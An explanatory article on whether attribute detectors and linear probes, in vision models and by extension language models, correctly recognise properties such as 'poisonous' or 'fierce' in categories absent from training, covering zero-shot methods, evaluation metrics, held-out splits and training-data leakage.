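# Do value-relevant attributes transfer correctly to categories a system never saw?

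## What it means for an attribute to transfer to an unseen category

An attribute is a property that many kinds of thing can share, such as striped, four-legged, poisonous or deceptive. A machine-learning system can learn an attribute from labelled examples of some kinds of thing and then apply it to a kind that was not in the examples. The attribute transfers if the system still applies it correctly to the new kind. Computer-vision researchers began studying this problem in 2009, mostly with animals and everyday objects. Their work was part of what became zero-shot learning, which means recognising kinds of thing without labelled training examples of them, usually from a description. The problem now arises for language models too, where the attributes of interest are properties of text, such as "deceptive" or "harmful".

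A value-relevant attribute is one that bears on how people ought to treat a thing or on whether it is dangerous. Whether a mushroom is poisonous is an example, whereas a mug's being cylindrical seldom matters much. Many value-relevant attributes can't be seen directly, so a detector has to infer them from other features that are visible.

### A mushroom example

Suppose a phone app has to flag poisonous mushrooms in photographs. Its makers train it on pictures of five species, labeled by an expert. Each species is a category (much of the literature writes "class"), and these five are the seen categories. Then a user photographs a deadly webcap. This species is an unseen category, and no other member of its genus is in the training set either. The makers can record what they know in a class-attribute table, with a row for each category and a column for each attribute.

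| Category | In training? | Gills | Ring on stem | Cup at base | Poisonous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death cap | seen | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Destroying angel | seen | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Field mushroom | seen | yes | yes | no | no |
| Chanterelle | seen | no | no | no | no |
| Penny bun | seen | no | no | no | no |
| Deadly webcap | unseen | yes | no | no | ? |

(The correct entry for the question mark is "yes", but the app doesn't have that information.) Real tables often use proportions instead of yes and no. *Tight Lower Bounds on Worst-Case Guarantees for Zero-Shot Learning with Attributes* (Mazzetto, Menghini and colleagues, 2022) defines each entry as the probability that an item of the category has the attribute. A lion's entry for "tail" would then be less than 1, because some photographs of lions don't show the tail.

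An attribute detector is a classifier trained on one column of the table, such as "poisonous", that takes a photograph and outputs a score for that attribute. In modern detectors, a large pretrained model usually first turns the photograph into an embedding, a long list of numbers, and similar pictures tend to get similar lists. The simplest detector that uses embeddings is a linear probe. It multiplies each number in the embedding *x* by a learned weight, adds up the results and compares the sum with a threshold *t*. If *w* is the list of weights, an item counts as poisonous when *w·x* > *t*. The weights define a direction in the space of embeddings, and the probe flags items that lie far enough along it. The procedure is the same with a language model, except that *x* comes from the model's internal numbers as it processes a text.

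For "poisonous" to transfer, then, webcaps have to fall on the correct side of a boundary that the makers fitted without any webcaps.

### Two ways of arriving at the attribute

The app could run the "poisonous" detector directly on the webcap. Or it could decide which known species the mushroom belongs to, or most resembles, and copy the "poisonous" entry from that species' row. *Learning Attributes Equals Multi-Source Domain Generalization* (Gan, Yang and Gong, 2016) compares direct attribute prediction with an indirect method, which first maps an item to the seen categories and then predicts its attributes from those.

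The direct route fails when the detector has learned a feature that merely accompanied the attribute in training. Both poisonous species in the table have a cup at the base of the stem, and none of the edible ones do. A detector that looked for cups would classify all five seen species correctly but would label the webcap safe. More photographs of the same five species wouldn't expose the fault. *Describing Objects by their Attributes* (Farhadi, Endres and colleagues, 2009) gives the standard example, a "wheel" detector trained on cars, buses, trains and motorbikes. Metal surrounds every wheel in those images, so the detector may learn "metallic" and then miss the wheels of a wooden carriage.

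The category route can go wrong even if every visible attribute is right. The webcap's first three entries differ from those of the field mushroom, the chanterelle and the penny bun in one place each, and from those of the two deadly species in two. The nearest rows are all edible, so the route predicts that the webcap is edible, but mushrooms with similar gills and rings can differ in their toxins. The route also gives every item the attributes of a typical member of its category, which is a problem when the item is unusual. Direct detectors have an advantage here because their output can contradict the category. Farhadi and colleagues used them to report missing features, such as an aeroplane with no visible wing, and a check by hand confirmed 68.2% of 752 such reports. Of 951 reports of features that did not belong, such as "skin" on a dining table, only 47.3% were correct.

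So the app gets the webcap wrong either way, but the fixes differ. The cup detector needs training data in which cups and poison don't always occur together. The category route needs categories that group mushrooms by toxin, or a rule for declining to answer when no row fits.

The direct route has a less obvious weakness, which is that a detector may learn the right attribute for the seen categories while the underlying model encodes that attribute differently in others. Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026), in *Do vision models know that three is three?*, tested for this in 46 vision encoders, the models that turn images into embeddings. They used ten contrasts, including clean against dirty and two against three. Within one kind of thing, such as kitchens, they paired each clean image with a dirty one that had a similar embedding, subtracted one embedding from the other, and measured how closely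 the differences aligned in direction. Within a single kind, agreement was above chance in 99.1% of tests. When the direction came from one kind, such as kitchens, and the pairs came from another, such as carpets, agreement was above chance in only 52.2% of tests.

The variation behind that second figure matters more than the average. For cleanliness, 11 of the 12 cross-kind comparisons were indistinguishable from chance in one encoder trained on category labels, but only one of the 12 was in CLIP, an encoder trained to match images with their captions. Across all the encoders, dry against wet transferred in 18.3% of comparisons and young against old in 94.6%. Sonthalia and colleagues suggest this is because age has the same visual cue, wrinkles, on a face as on a hand, while more abstract contrasts have no cue in common. If they're right, "poisonous" is probably one of the attributes that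 transfer poorly.

A direction that carried over could also serve as a linear probe on the new kind of thing, and encoders with more consistent directions gave more accurate probes. Finding the direction took no labels from the new kind, but to place the threshold, Sonthalia and colleagues used the new kind's average embedding, estimated from five labeled images of each value. An app shown its first webcap would have no such sample.

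### Three scores and a small calculation

Suppose a detector scores five mushrooms from unseen species: 0.9 (poisonous), 0.7 (edible), 0.6 (edible), 0.4 (poisonous) and 0.1 (edible).

- AUC, the area under the ROC curve, is the chance that a random positive item gets a higher score than a random negative one, with 0.5 for guessing and anything lower for a reversed ranking. Two poisonous and three edible mushrooms make six pairs, the poisonous one is ahead in four, and the AUC is 4/6, or 0.67.
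- Average precision goes down the ranked list, notes at each positive item what share of the items so far are positive, and averages those shares. Here they are 1/1 and 2/4, which gives 0.75.
- F1 combines precision (the share of flagged items that are positive) with recall (the share of positive items that get flagged) as their harmonic mean, and so depends on a threshold. At 0.5 the detector flags three mushrooms and is right about one, so precision is 1/3, recall is 1/2 and F1 is 0.40.

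Farhadi and colleagues chose AUC because it does not depend on how common an attribute is. But AUC ignores the threshold, which determines which mushrooms are flagged as dangerous. With an AUC of 0.67, this detector still misses one of the two dangerous mushrooms. F1 depends on how common the attribute is, so some researchers subtract the score expected from guessing. *Seeing What Tastes Good* (2025) uses the result, called F1 selectivity, to score linear probes on current models. The detector above has a selectivity of zero, because its F1 of 0.40 is the same as the average from flagging two of the five mushrooms at random. Even a positive selectivity needs careful interpretation, because an untrained model can have one too. In the same work, SigLIP, another encoder trained on images and text, scored 50.1 out of 100, and a copy with random weights scored 15.4.

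### What zero-shot learning leaves out

Most of the evidence on unseen categories comes from the reverse of the app's task. Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2009), in *Learning To Detect Unseen Object Classes by Between-Class Attribute Transfer*, set the pattern with Animals with Attributes, which joins over 30,000 images of 50 kinds of animal to an existing table of how strongly people associate 85 attributes with each. A person supplies the row for a new animal, and the system has to find which images show it. For the webcap, this would mean giving the app the complete row, including "poisonous: yes", and asking it to pick out the webcaps, whereas a user who has picked a mushroom needs the app to tell them whether it is poisonous.

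Zero-shot learning needs a person to supply a row of attributes for each new category. *Recovering the Missing Link* (2016) calls this a major drawback and tries to predict the row from the category's name, which helps only once the category has a name. Wah and Belongie's *Attribute-Based Detection of Unfamiliar Classes with Humans in the Loop* (2013) is closest to the safety problem. It separates unseen categories, which have a row but no training images, from "unfamiliar" ones, which have neither. For a system built on North American birds, an indigo bunting that is in the table but not in the training images is unseen, and a kiwi is unfamiliar. Their system only has to detect that a bird is unfamiliar, and an expert fills in the row. It achieved an AUC of 0.652 on a set drawn from 20 bird families.

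Wah and Belongie also assume that one fixed list of attributes will work for every bird, including unfamiliar ones. A new category then adds a row to the table of categories and attributes without changing the columns. An ontology shift changes the structure of the table itself. This would happen if "poisonous" turned out to describe the combination of a mushroom and alcohol rather than the mushroom alone.

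Attribute accuracy and category accuracy are separate measurements. Attribute accuracy is how well a system identifies the attribute itself in items from unseen categories, so it is direct evidence about the app. Zero-shot papers usually report category accuracy, which is how often such items get the right category name. This is indirect evidence, because it can change without any change in accuracy on the attribute that matters.

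Gan and colleagues report both attribute and naming scores for the same systems. On the animal images, two versions of their own method had nearly equal attribute AUC, 0.839 and 0.844 averaged over 85 attributes, but named 63.6% and 73.8% of the unseen animals correctly. They welcome this result because a small gain in the detectors produces a large gain in naming, but it also makes the naming score a poor guide to how good the detectors are. Compared with direct attribute prediction on the same image features, the better version raised category accuracy from 58.9% to 73.8% and improved 71 of the 85 attributes. The other 14 got no better, and you can't tell from a naming score whether the attribute that matters is among them.

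On bird images, the two measures even rank systems in opposite orders. Direct attribute prediction had an attribute AUC of 0.618 and named 10.5% of unseen birds correctly, while attribute label embedding had a slightly lower AUC, 0.603, but named 18.0% correctly. How the second method is trained explains much of this. *Label-Embedding for Image Classification* (2015) describes it as learning a matrix *W* that makes the score *θ(x)ᵀWφ(y)* higher for the right category than for the wrong ones, where *θ(x)* is the image's embedding and *φ(y)* is the category's row of attributes. Because the score is a total over all the attributes, training doesn't penalize errors on single attributes as long as the right category still scores highest.

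*Zero Shot Recognition with Unreliable Attributes* (2014) accounts for the attribute detectors' known biases when training the category models, so naming can improve without the detectors becoming any more accurate.

Low category accuracy is also an unreliable guide, because even with perfect detectors, naming can be no better than chance. Mazzetto and colleagues give a small example with two equally common categories, two attributes, and a table in which every entry is one half. The table is consistent with two cases, and the detectors make no mistakes in either. In one, items of the first category have both attributes or neither, while items of the second have exactly one, so counting the attributes names every item correctly. In the other, items of both categories have both attributes or neither, equally often, so every possible rule is wrong half the time.

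Few zero-shot papers report both how often a system names unseen categories correctly and how well it recovers their attributes. *Zero-Knowledge Zero-Shot Learning for Novel Visual Category Discovery* (2023) reports the two scores separately. SDGZSL, one of the systems it compares, named 33.6% of the unseen birds correctly but has no attribute score because it does not predict attributes.

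## Training attribute detectors and using them on new categories

Much of the later work on unseen categories builds on the method that Lampert and colleagues published with their animal photographs. The method detects attributes in a photograph and uses them to name the animal. The system trains detectors for attributes such as "spotted" on familiar animals, then looks for photographs that match a person's description of a new one, such as the leopard. In *Attribute-based classification for zero-shot learning of object categories*, Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2013) later tested the approach on two more datasets.

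The methods of that period are outdated, but they produce a score for each attribute, so they still show clearly how a detector responds to a kind of animal that was not in its training data.

### Direct Attribute Prediction

*A dataset for Attribute Based Classification* (2009), the Institute of Science and Technology Austria's download page for the data, traces the class-attribute table to a 1991 cognitive science paper by Daniel Osherson and others, published eighteen years before the dataset of photographs. Ten students judged which attributes go with which animals. According to *Label-Embedding for Image Classification*, averaging their votes gives a graded entry, and a threshold turns that into yes or no. The leopard's entry for "fierce" therefore records what ten students believed about leopards in general.

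*Zero-Shot Learning* (2017), a broad comparison of methods, points out that filling in a table of attributes by category takes little work. Fifty animals and 85 attributes make 4,250 entries, whereas judging each of the 30,475 photographs separately would take about 2.6 million decisions. The drawback is that all photographs of the same kind of animal get the same labels. If tigers are labelled fierce, photographs of sleeping tigers and cubs are labelled fierce too.

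The training set contains about 24,700 photographs of forty animals. About 6,200 photographs of the other ten animals are held out: chimpanzee, giant panda, hippopotamus, humpback whale, leopard, Persian cat, pig, raccoon, rat and seal. For each of 85 attributes, a classifier learns to separate photographs of training animals that have the attribute from photographs of those that don't. Each of these detectors takes a photograph *x* and returns the probability that its attribute is present.

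Direct Attribute Prediction, or DAP, then turns these probabilities into a name. It gives each unseen animal *z* the score

*score(z)* = ∏ₘ *p(aₘ = zₘ | x)* / *p(aₘ = zₘ)*

and picks the animal with the highest one. Here *zₘ* is the animal's table entry for attribute *m*. The numerator is the detector's probability that the photograph matches this entry, and the denominator is the share of seen animals that have the same entry. The rule comes from Bayes' theorem. The chance that a photograph shows a leopard is the chance that it has the leopard's whole row of attributes, times the chance that something with that row is a leopard. The second factor equals *p(leopard)* / *p(row)*. Lampert and colleagues treat all unseen animals as equally likely beforehand, so *p(leopard)* drops out, and they treat attributes as independent of one another, so each row's probability becomes a product. (Attributes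 are in fact often correlated.)

Take a photograph of a leopard, with three attributes and two candidate animals. All the numbers and table entries here are invented.

| Attribute | Detector's probability | Share of seen animals | Factor for leopard | Factor for seal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotted | 0.4 | 0.1 | yes: 0.4/0.1 = 4.00 | no: 0.6/0.9 = 0.67 |
| Lives in water | 0.4 | 0.2 | no: 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 | yes: 0.4/0.2 = 2.00 |
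| Fierce | 0.3 | 0.4 | yes: 0.3/0.4 = 0.75 | no: 0.7/0.6 = 1.17 |
| Product | | | 2.25 | 1.56 |

The leopard has the highest score, even though every detector gave its attribute a probability below 0.5. Without the denominators, the seal would have won, with 0.168 to the leopard's 0.072. Spots are rare among the seen animals, so a probability of 0.4 for "spotted" is four times what one would expect for a random photograph, and the division turns it into a factor of four in the leopard's score.

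The "fierce" detector got this photograph wrong. It returned 0.3, which is below the share of fierce animals in training, so its output counted against the leopard. The system still named the animal correctly, and the leopard's row correctly lists it as fierce. But for an animal that nobody has described, a user would have only the detector's 0.3.

### Two other routes to a name

Lampert and colleagues also tried the category route. Indirect Attribute Prediction, or IAP, trains a single classifier to choose among the forty seen animals. For a new photograph, the probability of an attribute is the total probability of the seen animals that have it:

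*p(aₘ = 1 | x)* = Σ *p(y | x)*, summed over the seen animals *y* whose entry for *m* is yes.

If the leopard photograph looks 40% like a bobcat, 30% like a dalmatian, 20% like a tiger and 10% like an otter, and the table calls only the bobcat and the tiger fierce, then the estimate for "fierce" is 0.6. The method then proceeds like DAP. The estimate is good here because leopards resemble other fierce cats. But it is always a weighted average of the table's values for familiar categories, so it can fail the same way the category route did for the webcap.

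In the 2009 test, Lampert and colleagues found that DAP correctly named 40.5% of the photographs of unseen animals and IAP 27.8%. Guessing among the ten animals would give 10%. An ordinary classifier, which needs labelled photographs of the animals it has to name, reached 65.9%. The gap between DAP and IAP seems to have come from their implementation, since *Zero-Shot Object Recognition System based on Topic Model* (2014) cites later figures of 41.4% for DAP and 42.2% for IAP.

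Label embedding, the next popular choice, trains for the name directly. The scoring function *θ(x)ᵀWφ(y)* appeared in the previous section, and the way *Label-Embedding for Image Classification* fits the matrix *W* shows what happens to the attributes. The procedure takes a training photograph and draws wrong categories until it finds one that scores too close to the right one, or above it. It then adds to *W* a small multiple of

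*θ(x)* [*φ(y)* − *φ(ȳ)*]ᵀ

where *y* is the right category and *ȳ* the wrong one. The bracket is the difference between two rows of the table, so any attribute on which the two animals agree drops out. A tiger mistaken for a lion hardly changes anything in the column for "fierce". Training improves an attribute only as far as that attribute helps to tell the seen animals apart, which may be a long way from reading it correctly.

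With the same image features, label embedding correctly named 48.5% of the photographs of unseen animals, and DAP named 41.0%. Some of that gain comes from the students' graded votes, which label embedding can use. When the table had only yes-or-no entries, label embedding's accuracy fell to between 41.8% and 44.6%, depending on how the entries were coded. Training for the name made a larger difference on birds. Even with yes-or-no entries, label embedding correctly named at least 19.6% of photographs from 50 unseen species, compared with 12.3% for DAP.

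Label embedding can also work without attributes, because *φ(y)* can be any list of numbers that describes a category. A category's place in a family tree of concepts gave 40.4% accuracy on the animals, and a summary of how Wikipedia uses its name gave 32.5%, both well above guessing. But such a system has no column for "fierce", so even when it names an animal correctly, another source is needed to tell whether the animal is dangerous.

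### Scores for single attributes

DAP's detectors had an average AUC of 0.727 across the 85 attributes on the ten unseen animals. The columns of *W* in label embedding can also serve as detectors, and they had the same average. AUC varied widely by attribute. With label embedding, "quadrupedal", "lives in the ocean" and "lives on the ground" all scored above 0.9. "Lives in plains", "hibernates" and "weak" scored below 0.5, which means the detectors tended to rank animals without the attribute above animals with it.

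The three successes may be less impressive than they seem. Of the ten unseen animals, only the humpback whale and the seal live in the sea, and a detector that only separated sea animals from land animals would do very well on "ocean" and "ground", and fairly well on "quadrupedal". The failures are harder to explain. Plains are visible in a photograph when the animal is standing on one, but a pig in a meadow has much the same background as a zebra on the savannah, and a photograph of an animal that lives on plains may well show it in a zoo.

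Because all photographs of an animal share one label, the AUC for an attribute is an average over pairs of animals, one with the attribute and one without. Suppose that three of the ten unseen animals have the attribute and that each animal has the same number of photographs. There are then 3 × 7 = 21 pairs. If the detector ranks all photographs of two of the three above those of the seven animals without the attribute, but ranks all photographs of the third below them, it gets 14 of the 21 pairs right. Its AUC is 0.67, which isn't far below the average of 0.727. A middling score can therefore come from a detector that is excellent on most animals but always wrong about one, as well as from one that is somewhat unreliable about all of them. If the attribute is a danger, accuracy on the other animals doesn't protect a user who meets the one the detector gets wrong.

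More photographs help up to a point. In *Learning Multiple Visual Tasks while Discovering their Structure* (2015), AUC on the ten unseen animals rose from 57.3% with 50 training images per category to 60.7% with 100 and 64.4% with 150. Two methods that trained the detectors jointly, so that they could share information, ended within 0.2 points of the separate detectors. But the number of training animals stayed at forty throughout, so a detector for "hibernates" had only forty answers to learn from, one per animal, however many photographs were used.

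### Properties that a photograph can't show

The table also has columns for "fierce", "timid", "smelly" and "hunter", which are the closest the animal data come to value-relevant attributes. None of them is a visible feature. A photograph doesn't record smell, so a "smelly" detector that scores well must be using other information in the image.

A detector might be relying on a visible trait that is really connected to the property. Animals that hunt tend to have claws, sharp teeth and forward-facing eyes, and a leopard has them for the same reason a tiger does, so a detector trained to recognize hunters has a fair chance of working on a new animal.

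The detector may instead have learned which animals were labelled "yes". The skunk is one of the forty seen animals, so a detector can get "smelly" right on skunk images in training by recognising skunks. It is then a version of IAP in which the step through the familiar categories happens inside the classifier. Training doesn't penalise this, because every image of a species has the same label. Given a raccoon, such a detector would in effect measure how much it looks like a skunk.

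The circumstances of the photograph are a third candidate. People photograph pets indoors and from close up, and deer from far away, so a detector could learn to treat a blurred background as a sign of "timid". This would work for many wild animals but fail in a petting zoo, where people photograph the animals from close up.

The hippopotamus is a good test because it is a bulky plant-eater that is also very dangerous to people. Of the seen animals, it probably most resembles the rhinoceros, the elephant, the ox and the cow, so whether a detector calls it fierce will depend largely on what the students thought of those animals. The answer key also comes from the students' judgments. If they had thought hippopotamuses were placid, a detector that agreed would be marked correct, even though that mistake could kill someone.

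Published scores give some reason for pessimism about such attributes, since detectors for "hibernates" and "weak", which a photograph doesn't show directly, both scored worse than chance. But two attributes out of 85 are little evidence, and invisibility can't be the whole explanation, because some clearly visible attributes also transfer badly.

### Labelling each image separately

That last finding comes from Farhadi and colleagues, who worked at the same time as Lampert's group but focused more on describing objects than on naming them. A system trained only to recognize horses and people cannot sensibly label a centaur, but one trained on attributes can at least report legs, a torso and a head. They also paid online workers to mark 64 attributes on individual objects from 20 familiar categories. For the test, they gathered images of 12 new categories that resembled the old ones but combined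 attributes differently, such as wolves where the training set had dogs. Such labels are noisy, and even the researchers agreed with one another on only 84.3% of them.

On new images of the familiar categories, the detectors had an AUC of 0.834. On categories they hadn't trained on, the detectors for "engine", "snout" and "furry" still worked well, but those for "wing", "door", "headlight" and "taillight" did not. Headlights are easy to see, so the "headlight" detector probably failed for the same reason as the "metallic" detector, which had learned to detect wheels.

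Farhadi and colleagues addressed this by selecting image features within one category at a time. To build a "wheel" detector, they looked for features that separate cars with visible wheels from cars without, did the same for motorbikes, buses and trains, and then trained one detector on the pooled features. Both groups of cars are made of metal, so features that indicate metal don't help separate them and tend not to be selected. When the system had to recognise the twelve new categories from a written list of attributes alone, this method raised accuracy from 25.2% to 32.5%, about the same as using ordinary image features with eight labelled images per category. It also raised the share of correct reports of missing features from 54.8% to 68.2%.

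The remedy works only if some members of a category have the attribute and others lack it. The animal table has no such categories, because the students judged whole species. Labelling each photograph separately might make the remedy work for "fierce", if people could agree on which tigers look fierce. It wouldn't help with "poisonous" in the mushroom app, because all death caps are poisonous. The remedy is better suited to "deceptive", because honest and deceptive examples of the same kind of text can be compared, such as two sales letters for the same product.

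Even when attributes were better separated, detectors were less useful for categories they hadn't been trained on. Farhadi and colleagues used detectors from the old categories as input to an ordinary classifier for the twelve new ones, this time with labelled training images, and it classified 69.8% of objects correctly. Accuracy was 74.7% with detectors trained on the new categories themselves, and 72.7% with the original image features and no attributes, so the transferred attributes were slightly worse than none at this task.

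### Accuracy since then

Category accuracy has roughly doubled since 2009. Researchers now mostly use a successor dataset with the same design, which has 37,322 images of 50 animals and again 85 attributes. ISTA gathered the freely licensed photographs from Flickr and other public sources in 2016. On this dataset, the system in *Fine-Grained Zero-Shot Learning with Attribute-Centric Representations* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) correctly named 79.1% of the photographs of unseen animals. It chose among only the ten unseen animals, which is easier than choosing among familiar and new animals together. The paper compares this result with two other 2025 methods, at 76.6% and 69.8%, and one from 2022, at 78.4%, so progress on the animals has been slow lately. On the bird images, where DAP had reached 12.3%, the 2025 system reached 80.9%.

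Much of the long-run rise comes from better image features. Chen and colleagues start from a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. With a simple attribute layer on top, that network scores 61.4% on the newer dataset. Their own design raises this to 79.1% by sending different patches of the image to small specialist networks, each meant to handle a related group of attributes such as colours or shapes.

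That design is meant to keep attributes separate inside the model, so it should help with detecting attributes as well as naming categories. The evidence for this is a set of heat maps showing where in a photograph the model responds to a given attribute. For birds, the response to a white throat falls on the throat and the response to a solid-coloured breast falls on the breast. Chen and colleagues report accuracies only for naming categories, and anyone can check the attributes in the heat maps by looking at the bird.

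## Choosing which categories to hold out

A tester can check directly whether an attribute transfers by keeping some categories out of training and scoring the attribute on them. The result depends heavily on which categories the tester holds out. Suppose the makers of the mushroom app have photographs of a hundred species and hold out twenty at random. The death cap may end up in training and the destroying angel, a similar-looking relative, in the test. A detector that has learned only what death caps look like would label the destroying angel poisonous, and the tester would count this as successful transfer.

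A random split is unlikely to avoid such overlap. If 80% of categories go into training, there is an 80% chance that a test category's only close relative is among them. For a test category with three close relatives, the chance that at least one is in training is over 99% (1 − 0.2³). Household objects have many relatives, so a random split is likely to put similar objects on both sides, such as mugs in training and cups in the test. FSC-147, a dataset for counting objects in photographs, has no category in both training and test, but *Count Anything* (2026) points out that it still contains pairs as close as kidney beans and red beans.

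### Five ways to split the same objects

*Not All Splits Are Equal* (Fircă, Bărbălau and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect by splitting one dataset in five ways. The dataset, from *Seeing What Tastes Good*, covers 1,854 kinds of concrete object, each with a set of photographs. Its attributes are phrases volunteers wrote when psychologists asked them to describe things, such as "has four legs", "tastes good" and "is dangerous". Volunteers leave a lot out (they listed teeth for tigers but not for cats), so *Seeing What Tastes Good* used the language model GPT-4o to fill in every attribute for every object. This raised the number of objects marked dangerous from 121 to 299. On a sample of ten attributes, GPT-4o reproduced 94–100% of the volunteers' entries, but that check doesn't detect objects it added wrongly.

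For each attribute, Fircă and colleagues trained a linear probe on embeddings from four vision models. SigLIP and CLIP had learned from images with captions, Swin-V2 and DINOv3 from images alone. One split was random. In the other four, they tried to keep similar objects on the same side, give both sides a similar share of positive examples, and put about 80% of the objects in training, though for some attributes the training share could fall to 50%. Of 277 attributes, 211 could meet these conditions. The five splits were:

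- Random, which is the usual practice.
- Language-model pairs. ChatGPT-4o picked out near-duplicates such as cup and mug, and both went into training. Its groups covered only 12% of the objects.
- Similarity. The objects whose embeddings lay closest to some other object's went into training. About 60% of objects remained outside any group.
- Clusters. An algorithm sorted all the objects into 100 clusters by their embeddings, and each cluster went to one side as a whole.
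- Supercategories. Human annotators had sorted the objects into 53 broad groups, such as "container", and each group went to one side as a whole.

| Split | SigLIP | CLIP | Swin-V2 | DINOv3 | Correlation with supercategory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 45.0 | 43.6 | 43.2 | 40.0 | 0.37 |
| Language-model pairs | 43.7 | 42.0 | 42.0 | 38.2 | 0.36 |
| Similarity | 42.8 | 40.9 | 39.2 | 36.9 | 0.36 |
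| Clusters | 39.9 | 38.6 | 34.3 | 34.3 | 0.12 |
| Supercategories | 32.1 | 33.2 | 25.1 | 27.1 | 0.06 |

The columns for the four models give F1 selectivity (F1 minus the score from guessing) on a 100-point scale. Separating only the near-duplicates makes little difference, because most objects still have related objects on the other side of the split. Separating whole supercategories lowers CLIP's score by 24%, SigLIP's by 29%, DINOv3's by 32% and Swin-V2's by 42%. It also changes which model looks best. Swin-V2 is almost level with CLIP on the random split but 8 points behind on the supercategory split, so a developer who compared them only on a random split would not see this difference.

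For the last column, Fircă and colleagues found the supercategory that best matched each attribute and calculated the share of positive objects that belonged to it. If 270 of 300 tasty objects were foods, for example, "tastes good" would get 0.9. If the largest group among 300 dangerous objects was weapons, with 60, "is dangerous" would get 0.2. They then correlated these shares with the probes' scores across all the attributes. A high correlation means that probes do best on attributes that nearly coincide with a supercategory, as one would expect if they had learned "food" instead of "tastes good".

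It doesn't prove that they took this shortcut, since an attribute is also easier to learn when its positive examples all look alike. *Seeing What Tastes Good* computed the same correlation on random splits and found 0.34 even for an untrained network, against 0.41 to 0.59 for trained vision models. The fall from 0.37 to 0.06 is better read as a check that the supercategory split did its job, because a probe can't profit from recognising food if all the food is on one side. (The 0.06 seems to average the four models' correlations without their signs. Swin-V2's was −0.14, and with signs the average is about −0.02.)

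### How much of the fall comes from unfamiliarity

The supercategory split also changes how many positive examples are available for training. An attribute with 40 positive objects has 32 for training in an 80–20 split but perhaps only 20 in a 50–50 split. A probe trained on fewer examples would do worse even on familiar kinds of object. Fircă and colleagues acknowledge that groups this large make it hard to keep the share of positives even.

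An uneven share of positives would affect the score directly. For example, a probe might find 60% of positive objects and wrongly flag 5% of the others. If 10% of the test objects are positive, its F1 is 0.585, guessing would score about 0.10, and its selectivity is 48.5. If only 5% are positive, the same probe has an F1 of 0.471 and a selectivity of 42.1, a drop of 6.4 points, which is half of SigLIP's loss. A random split with the same number of positives on each side for each attribute would separate these effects from unfamiliarity, but Fircă and colleagues don't report one.

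An older experiment on birds comes closer to holding the numbers fixed. In *Link the head to the "beak"*, Elhoseiny, Zhu and colleagues (2017) built a system that names unseen birds from encyclopedia articles. They tested it on two splits of the same collection, each with 323 kinds of bird in training and 81 in the test. When the test birds had close relatives in training, the system named 30.3% of photographs correctly. When whole groups were held out, so that no albatrosses were in training if any were in the test, it named 8.1% correctly. On the other bird collection they used, accuracy fell from 37.2% on the first kind of split to 9.7% on the second. They say the easier split is the conventional one, so many published naming scores for birds come from tests on species with close relatives in training.

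However, the fall in naming accuracy probably overstates how much an attribute detector would lose. Holding out all the albatrosses also puts them all in the test together, so the system has to choose between their names, which a detector doesn't have to do.

*ImageAttributionBench* (2026) avoids that problem because the property it tests, which AI model generated a picture, has nothing to do with what the picture shows. A detector trained on pictures of cats became less accurate as the test pictures became less similar in meaning to cats. Distance from the training categories also mattered in brain decoding, where a system tries to recover what a person is looking at from a brain scan. In *Concept Generalization in Visual Brain Decoding via Encoder-Generated fMRI* (2026), leaving one category out of training reduced object recall by 18%, and leaving out a whole supercategory reduced it by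 34%. Unfamiliarity therefore probably explains a good part of the fall that Fircă and colleagues found, though their experiment can't show how much.

All four models still did much better than guessing on the hardest split. They also scored above 15.4, the score of the untrained SigLIP on random splits, so the probes must have learned something that carries over between very different kinds of object. But a selectivity of 32 is low for a safety device. If a tenth of the test objects are dangerous, that selectivity corresponds to an F1 of about 0.42. A probe with equal precision and recall would then miss 58% of the dangerous objects, and 58% of its alarms would be false.

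### Categories the encoder was trained on

Even a strict split of the labelled data can leave a second leak, because the encoder's own training data may include the held-out categories.

*Zero-Shot Learning* found this in the standard animal test. The usual encoder, ResNet, had learned to recognise a thousand categories from ImageNet, including six of the ten "unseen" animals: the chimpanzee, giant panda, leopard, Persian cat, pig and hippopotamus. The thousand also included seven of the twelve new categories from Farhadi and colleagues, but only one of the 50 test birds. The paper replaced the standard splits with new ones of the same size that had no test categories among the thousand. With ResNet features, label embedding's accuracy on unseen animals fell from 78.6% to 59.9%, and DAP's fell from 57.1% to 44.1%. On the birds, where there had been almost no overlap, label embedding's accuracy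 rose from 53.2% to 54.9%.

The leak may not explain the whole drop in accuracy on the animal data, because the repaired split also tests different animals. These include dolphins and seals, which may be easy to confuse. More than half of the test categories had leaked in the data from Farhadi and colleagues, yet nine of thirteen methods scored higher after the repair, so the new test categories must have been easier for them. The best evidence for a leak is that every method was more accurate on the overlapping categories than on the others in the old splits.

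All of these scores measure naming, and the leak might matter less for attributes. ImageNet's labels can teach an encoder which photographs show leopards, but not that leopards are fierce. Captions can include that information. A web photograph of a webcap may well have a caption containing the word "deadly", and an encoder that learned from such captions could place webcaps near other deadly things before the app's makers train any detector.

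### When the training data come from the whole web

CLIP learned from 400 million captioned images, so it's hard to find a category it never saw. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) counted how often 4,029 concepts from common tests occur in web-scale training sets. They counted an image only if its caption named the concept and an image-tagging model found the concept in the picture. CLIP models' accuracy on a concept rose by roughly the same number of points with each tenfold increase in its count. The pattern remained after the researchers removed the 50 million images most similar to the test sets from a training set of 200 million. High "zero-shot" scores for such models therefore depend a lot on the tested concepts being common in training.

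The same doubt applies to the supercategory split. Holding out all containers makes containers new to the probe, but CLIP's training images surely included many cups. The results of Fircă and colleagues show how well a probe extends to kinds of object it has no labels for, but not how the whole system would handle something that was also new to the encoder.

Testers can go badly wrong if they judge whether a category is new to a model by whether it recognises the category's name, which they may do because many developers don't publish their training data. Gare, Shi and colleagues (2026) report in *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names* that CLIP reaches only 3% accuracy on iNaturalist, a large collection of photographs of living things, when it has to choose among scientific names such as *Cristidiscoidea*. Its text encoder, the part that processes words, can't parse them. Gare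 and colleagues then replaced each name with ordinary visual words, chosen from a list of about 600 by comparing them with a few labelled photographs per category. Accuracy rose to 7.25%, even though most of the words were meant for describing people. That is still poor, but it shows that the image embeddings held usable information about the species that CLIP couldn't use when it was given only the scientific names.

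A simpler change of name had a much larger effect on bird recognition. In *Prompting Scientific Names for Zero-Shot Species Recognition*, Parashar, Lin and colleagues (2023) gave an open-source version of CLIP the same photographs of 200 bird species with two sets of names. It named 6% correctly from the scientific names and 56% from the common English ones, so the birds were evidently familiar to the model. Its training data included 190 of the 200 scientific names, so finding a name there doesn't prove that the model can use it.

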